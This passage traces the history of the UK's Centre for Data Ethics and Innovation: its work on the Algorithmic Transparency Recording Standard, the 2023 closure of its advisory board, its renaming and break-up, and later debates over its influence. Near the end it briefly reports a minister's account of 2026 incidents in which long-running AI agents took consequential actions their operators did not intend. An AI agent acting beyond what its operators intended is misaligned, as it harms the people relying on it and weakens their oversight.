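The CDEI worked on algorithmic transparency under both of its theories of change, beginning with the mandatory duty it proposed in the bias review. Unless public bodies publish information about their algorithms, people may not know that an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which makes the decision hard to question. The government's offer of a pilot partly followed the recommendation, in which the CDEI, as quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, asked the government to define the duty more precisely and to test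 it. According to *Government review calls for mandatory transparency in public sector use of algorithms* (Trendall, 2020), the CDEI was already working on a pilot when the review came out.

The CDEI and the Central Digital and Data Office developed what became the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the government published the first version in November 2021. Its template covers how a tool affects decisions, the role of humans, the data it uses and its risks. The Cabinet Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) gave priority to tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and to certain tools that influence decisions with public effects.

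Pilots followed in the first half of 2022. Central government bodies, police forces and regulators produced the first six records, according to the developers' account on OECD OPSI, a site about public sector innovation. The developers also consulted the public and held supplier discussions attended by nearly 100 people from the private sector. They published a revised template in January 2023.

Few organisations used the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). In March 2024 the National Audit Office found that only eight of the 32 bodies that answered its question were "always or usually compliant", as Computer Weekly reported. By then the government had changed its policy, announcing on 6 February 2024 that all central departments would have to use the ATRS and that it intended to extend the requirement to the rest of the public sector later.

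To improve support ahead of the change, the RTA and the Central Digital and Data Office set up a searchable website for the records and invited teams to join groups that would write and publish their records together over about nine weeks (Responsible Tech Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024).

Departments did not get the detailed rules until 17 December 2024, when the UK government published the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). The rules cover tools that significantly influence a decision with a public effect, or that interact directly with the public. Whether a tool is covered depends on how an organisation uses it. Software that turns handwriting into text is not covered if an archive uses it on old documents, but may be if a department uses it on application forms, because people with unusual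 handwriting could lose out. The rules applied first to sixteen ministerial departments and the tax authority, then to the remaining departments and to public agencies that serve or regularly deal with the public. These organisations may leave out information that they could withhold under freedom of information law, and in rare cases may keep the whole record secret.

This is narrower than the duty on the whole public sector that the CDEI had recommended. Councils and police forces, the public bodies at the centre of the bias review, can still choose whether to publish. Some do, including Camden Council, which has a record for a tool that identifies tenants falling behind with their rent.

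The requirement is also government policy, not law. Its main sanction is financial, as a department seeking approval for some kinds of digital spending has to explain how it is complying. However, the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection.

In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk. DSIT had told the committee that more records should appear and that the pace was increasing. The committee asked DSIT to write within six months about how well departments were complying and what it would do about the gaps. In its formal reply, published in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), the government promised to publish records by the end of the year for every relevant tool that departments had identified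 by March 2025. It also said that officials now checked for ATRS compliance when they reviewed digital spending on AI above certain thresholds.

The government met the target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. But the target covered only tools that departments had identified themselves, and it excluded their agencies, so the register may still be incomplete.

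Two of the counts below come from the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) and a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).

| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2023 | 6 | OECD OPSI |
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
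| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| July 2025 | More than 70 | Parallel Parliament |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

In November 2025 another minister gave Parliament a figure of "over 36", according to Parallel Parliament. This was much lower than earlier counts, probably because the number was old rather than because departments had withdrawn records.

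The mandate seems to account for most of the increase in published records. For more than two years, public bodies had a template, guidance and a team willing to help them, and they published about seven records. The increase came after the government made publication compulsory. Public bodies published fewer than three records a month from March 2024 to January 2025, and an average of about six a month over the following fifteen months. The faster pace began around the time departments received the detailed rules and MPs started asking questions, so either could have contributed.

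The voluntary years were still useful. The pilots exposed problems with the form, and the developers used the time to write guidance on protecting security and suppliers' intellectual property, and on preventing people from using a record to cheat the system. Departments could have raised all these issues as objections to a duty imposed in 2021. But most of the pilots' lessons were in the template by January 2023, so the case for a year or so of testing is stronger than the case for more than two years of voluntary use.

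Since publication became compulsory, departments have at least had to go through their own organisations and list the tools that fall under the rules. It is much less certain whether the requirement has changed how they design or use those tools. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service still planned to assess whether the records were achieving their original purpose, and the government planned to study their effect on public trust from that summer. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed the new records but thought much remained to be done, noting that only four in ten people trusted the government to be transparent about its use of data (UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*).

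## The end of the separate organisation and the dispute over its influence

The RTA lasted only five weeks after departments received the detailed transparency rules. By then it had moved to a different department, lost its advisory board and taken a new name.

The CDEI moved from DCMS to DSIT in 2023. A former senior official, quoted anonymously in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, said people at the CDEI had assumed at the start that it would eventually leave government or become an arm's-length body. The move made that look less likely than ever, but it changed little in practice, because the CDEI had belonged to a department since 2018 and ministers had refused it a statutory footing in 2021.

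### The closure of the advisory board

The advisory board met for the last time on 5 September 2023 and closed four days later. DSIT made no public announcement. The Record broke the news later that month, and reported that the government had edited the board's web page in a way that sent no email alert to subscribers. The people involved gave different accounts:

- Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and the board's interim chair, told The Record that "there was no conversation with me" beforehand.
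- Another member, who spoke anonymously, had assumed the board would continue. Around August, members learned at short notice that it would not, and that the CDEI would instead call on individual experts from a pool when a project needed them.
- The CDEI minutes for 5 September show Lawrence opening the meeting by noting that it was the last. Whittingdale, by then a DSIT minister, came to thank the members and said the department would like to go on using their expertise. The CDEI minutes for the previous meeting, on 20 June, do not mention closure.
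- DSIT replied that it had appointed the members for fixed terms and was now using a broader group of experts "beyond a formal Board structure". A source in the department said the members had served their full terms and "engaged positively" in the changes, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board* (2023).

These accounts are mostly consistent. Whittingdale announced the board on 10 September 2021, almost exactly two years before it closed. That timing supports DSIT's point about fixed terms and makes "sacks" too strong a word. Lawrence evidently knew about the closure by 5 September. The complaint was probably that nobody had consulted the chair before the decision, and DSIT did not answer it.

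The government recruited a second board when the first board's terms ended in 2021, so the end of the second board's terms also does not explain why it appointed nobody to follow them. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) quotes the anonymous member as saying there was "certainly an option for the board to continue".

It was not clear who would give advice instead. The anonymous member understood that the pool would consist of outside experts. But when Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford and a former member of the first board, asked about the board in the House of Lords, the minister Viscount Camrose replied that the CDEI would use "a broader pool of expertise from across" DSIT (Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023)). That could mean civil servants. Even a pool of outside experts would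 have been a weaker check than the board, whose members came through the public appointments process, met as a group and published minutes. Much of what is publicly known about disagreements within the CDEI comes from those minutes.

### The new name and the division of the work

On 6 February 2024 the CDEI became the RTA. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024) said the new name reflected its mission more accurately, because it developed tools and techniques that helped organisations adopt AI responsibly. The new name dropped the word "ethics", whose absence from the National Data Strategy had worried the first board. The organisation's role had already changed in 2021. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister in the Labour government that took office in July 2024, later told Parliament that the remit had not changed with the name, although the functions had evolved since 2018 (Parallel Parliament's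 *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025)).

The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) announced its closure on 22 January 2025 in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). DSIT had enlarged the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds and oversees digital services across government, and set up an AI Opportunities Unit. It divided most of the RTA's work between the two. The official reason was that specialists in responsible technology should work close to the teams driving adoption.

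In October 2025 Murray answered several written questions about what had happened to the RTA, and two of the answers conflict. On 20 October Murray said that the RTA's public sector work, including algorithmic transparency and privacy-enhancing technologies, had moved to GDS (Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025)). The next day, in reply to a question about staff numbers, Murray said there was "no direct equivalence" between the functions of the RTA and GDS, and that DSIT had integrated the RTA's functions into "other DSIT policy teams" (Parallel Parliament).

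The first answer is more reliable, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) had written in May that the ATRS team was now part of it. The question was about equivalent functions, and the work on the ATRS was one of them. In the second answer, Murray may have meant that no single team in GDS matched the old RTA, since former RTA staff there worked alongside an existing data ethics team.

The second answer also omitted the number requested. Murray said the RTA had about 32.9 full-time-equivalent staff at the end of the 2023/24 financial year, but did not say how many people were doing the same work in 2025. The CDEI had reported 46 staff in 2021, though that may be a headcount that includes part-timers. The organisation therefore probably shrank before the government divided it, but it is unclear whether the number of staff doing its work has fallen further since.

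### After the abolition of DSIT

In July 2026 the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave the official reason that technology and innovation are the foundation of every industry and public service, not separate sectors. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, the public sector's adoption of AI and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. GDS moved to an enlarged DCMS, so the transparency team returned to the department that had set up the CDEI.

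| Work | From January 2025 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic transparency | GDS, in DSIT | GDS, in DCMS |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | GDS, in DSIT | GDS, in DCMS |
| AI assurance | AI Opportunities Unit, in DSIT | Probably the Cabinet Office, with AI strategy |
| Research on public attitudes | Digital Inclusion team, in DSIT | Probably DCMS |

The last two rows are inferences. The Cabinet Office did not mention the assurance team when it announced the changes. DCMS took over digital inclusion, according to Privacy Laws & Business's *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026), and the public attitudes team had been working in that area. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained in August that ministers had not confirmed where each team would go (Markson, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, 2026). In September the government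 told the committee that it had still not settled where a small number of policy areas would go, and that it expected to finish by the end of the month (MLex, *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry*, 2026).

The break-up partly defeated the purpose of the 2025 division, when DSIT split up the RTA to put its specialists next to the people driving AI adoption. Eighteen months later, the lead on adoption across the civil service moved to the Cabinet Office, while the transparency specialists went to DCMS with GDS. Civil Service World's *AI strategy is only as strong as its digital and data foundations* (2026) argues more generally that separating AI policy from digital and data policy makes good decisions harder. GDS still works on its own AI projects, so the specialists keep some contact with delivery teams.

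### The new advisory panel

When the RTA closed, it promised that GDS would set up a Responsible AI Advisory Panel. GDS asked for expressions of interest in July 2025 (Government Digital Service's *DSIT seeks AI experts for new Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2025)), and the panel first met on 2 March 2026, two and a half years after the old board closed. Jeni Tennison, a former chief executive of the Open Data Institute, chairs the panel. Its 14 other members include Lawrence and people from a trade union body, a bank and local government (Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*).

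The panel has begun to work on some of the old board's subjects. At its second meeting, in June, it discussed at length the ATRS and how the government tells the public about its AI tools. It also examined Gov Voice, a programme to use voice AI in government call centres, and stressed that the government should measure public trust and results for users as well as efficiency (Government Digital Service).

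In the Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026), Tennison called the panel a pilot and "not a governance body", and said it could not provide assurance that public bodies were using AI responsibly. The panel concentrates on the public sector, whereas the old board also advised on AI assurance for private companies. It plans to publish an independent report at the end of its first term. Its future after that is uncertain, and a similar group advising on the National Data Library, a government data-sharing project, ended in September 2026 after one year (*National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026)).

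### Was the CDEI too close to government?

In 2018, some respondents doubted that a body with close links to industry could challenge bad practice. After 2021, critics worried more about the CDEI's closeness to ministers. The anonymous board member told The Record that the variety of members' backgrounds had helped make the CDEI independent, and was unsure what would happen without them.

The members used that independence at their last meeting. With Whittingdale in the room, they criticised the framing of the government's upcoming AI Safety Summit and asked how DSIT, with its competing priorities, would continue to support the CDEI's work. The minutes record the minister's thanks but do not include an answer to the question.

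The best defence of the CDEI's closeness to government is that it gave the organisation access. Marion Oswald, a law professor who had served on the board, wrote that the CDEI filled the role of expert critical friend "perhaps uniquely within a government structure" (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, *Championing responsible innovation*, 2023). Praise was to be expected on the CDEI's own blog, but even the anonymous member who regretted the closure said that staff had always taken the board's advice into account. By September 2023 the CDEI was leading work on the government's response to a Lords inquiry into large language models, a job that ministers would be unlikely to give an outside watchdog.

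The same example shows the disadvantage of being close to a department, which can redirect its own staff. The board worried that the extra work on the summit and on frontier AI was leaving too few people for algorithmic transparency. Being closer to government gave the CDEI more influence over subjects that were current priorities, but less freedom to keep working on subjects that no longer were.

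### Power over public bodies

The CDEI could not make public bodies take part in its programmes, and ministers did little to help it before 2024. The anonymous board member was "surprised and disappointed" that the government had not promoted the ATRS in its AI white paper of March 2023. On-the-record evidence also supports this complaint. In June 2023 the board stressed the importance of promoting the government's transparency work to the Office for AI, the government's AI policy unit. Oswald wrote that the ATRS deserved to be "more widely known and adopted".

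Policing is a more serious example. In 2020 the CDEI warned that nobody was responsible for overseeing data analytics in police forces. In March 2022 the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee concluded that police were using AI and algorithms without thoroughly examining whether they worked or what effects they had. The people in charge were, in words quoted by Computer Weekly, "making it up as they go along". The committee's finding was about the police, not the CDEI, but it suggests that the CDEI's warning had made little difference.

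Campaigners were still making similar complaints in 2026. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group called public sector AI opaque and unaccountable and asked for regulation based on human rights. Three MPs, from Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens, supported the call.

In the CDEI's defence, it had recommended a compulsory transparency duty in 2020. It had also helped to design and test a template that was available when ministers required departments to publish records, five months after the board closed. But the CDEI depended on ministers to impose the duty, and they took more than three years to do so.

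### Ministers' interest

By 2023 the CDEI had worked under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state. The former senior official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing", and that the Office for AI had the same problem, with white papers repeatedly delayed. Computer Weekly attributed these remarks to a board member, but The Record conducted the interview. Taylor had made a similar point publicly in 2021. The second board began and ended with an interim chair.

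Natalie Cramp, chief executive of the data company Profusion, told Computing that closing the board was another sign that the government had no coherent strategy for data and AI.

The centre's programmes continued after it ceased to be a separate organisation. Labour ministers kept the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the assurance programme, and in March 2026 the Government Digital Service evaluated how far the standard's records increase public understanding and trust (*Working in the open*). Work with the United States on privacy-enhancing technologies led to a pilot in cancer research, according to the government blog Data in government. Ministers of two parties evidently found this work useful.

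This is good evidence that the CDEI had some lasting influence, but it does not address the worry that nobody had taken over its original task of finding gaps in the rules. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators would leave the technology "only partially regulated", as quoted by Computer Weekly.

### The turn to frontier AI

In 2023 the government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce to study the risks of the most advanced models, with a budget of £100 million, more than twenty times the CDEI's 2021/22 budget. According to the anonymous board member, the taskforce focused on generative AI and long-term threats to national security, while the CDEI studied tools that organisations were already using. The member suspected that politicians found future risks easier, because looking closely at current systems raises awkward questions about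 the policies those systems serve. Lawrence thought the focus on artificial general intelligence was misleading, because even someone who accepted the idea would have to decide what to do about it now.

Later events have weakened part of this criticism, because they show that the government was right in 2023 to prepare for risks from advanced AI. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about several incidents that summer in which AI agents left to work for hours or days had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had all reported cases. According to the institute's tests, the length of the cyber tasks that the most advanced models could handle reliably had been doubling every five months since late 2024.

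It did not have to neglect other risks to do so. Software that flags benefit claimants for fraud checks can treat people unfairly no matter how capable the newest models become, and overseeing it costs little compared with a £100 million taskforce. In September 2023 the board recorded a modest concern that the CDEI should have enough staff to keep up its transparency work while the government prepared for the summit.
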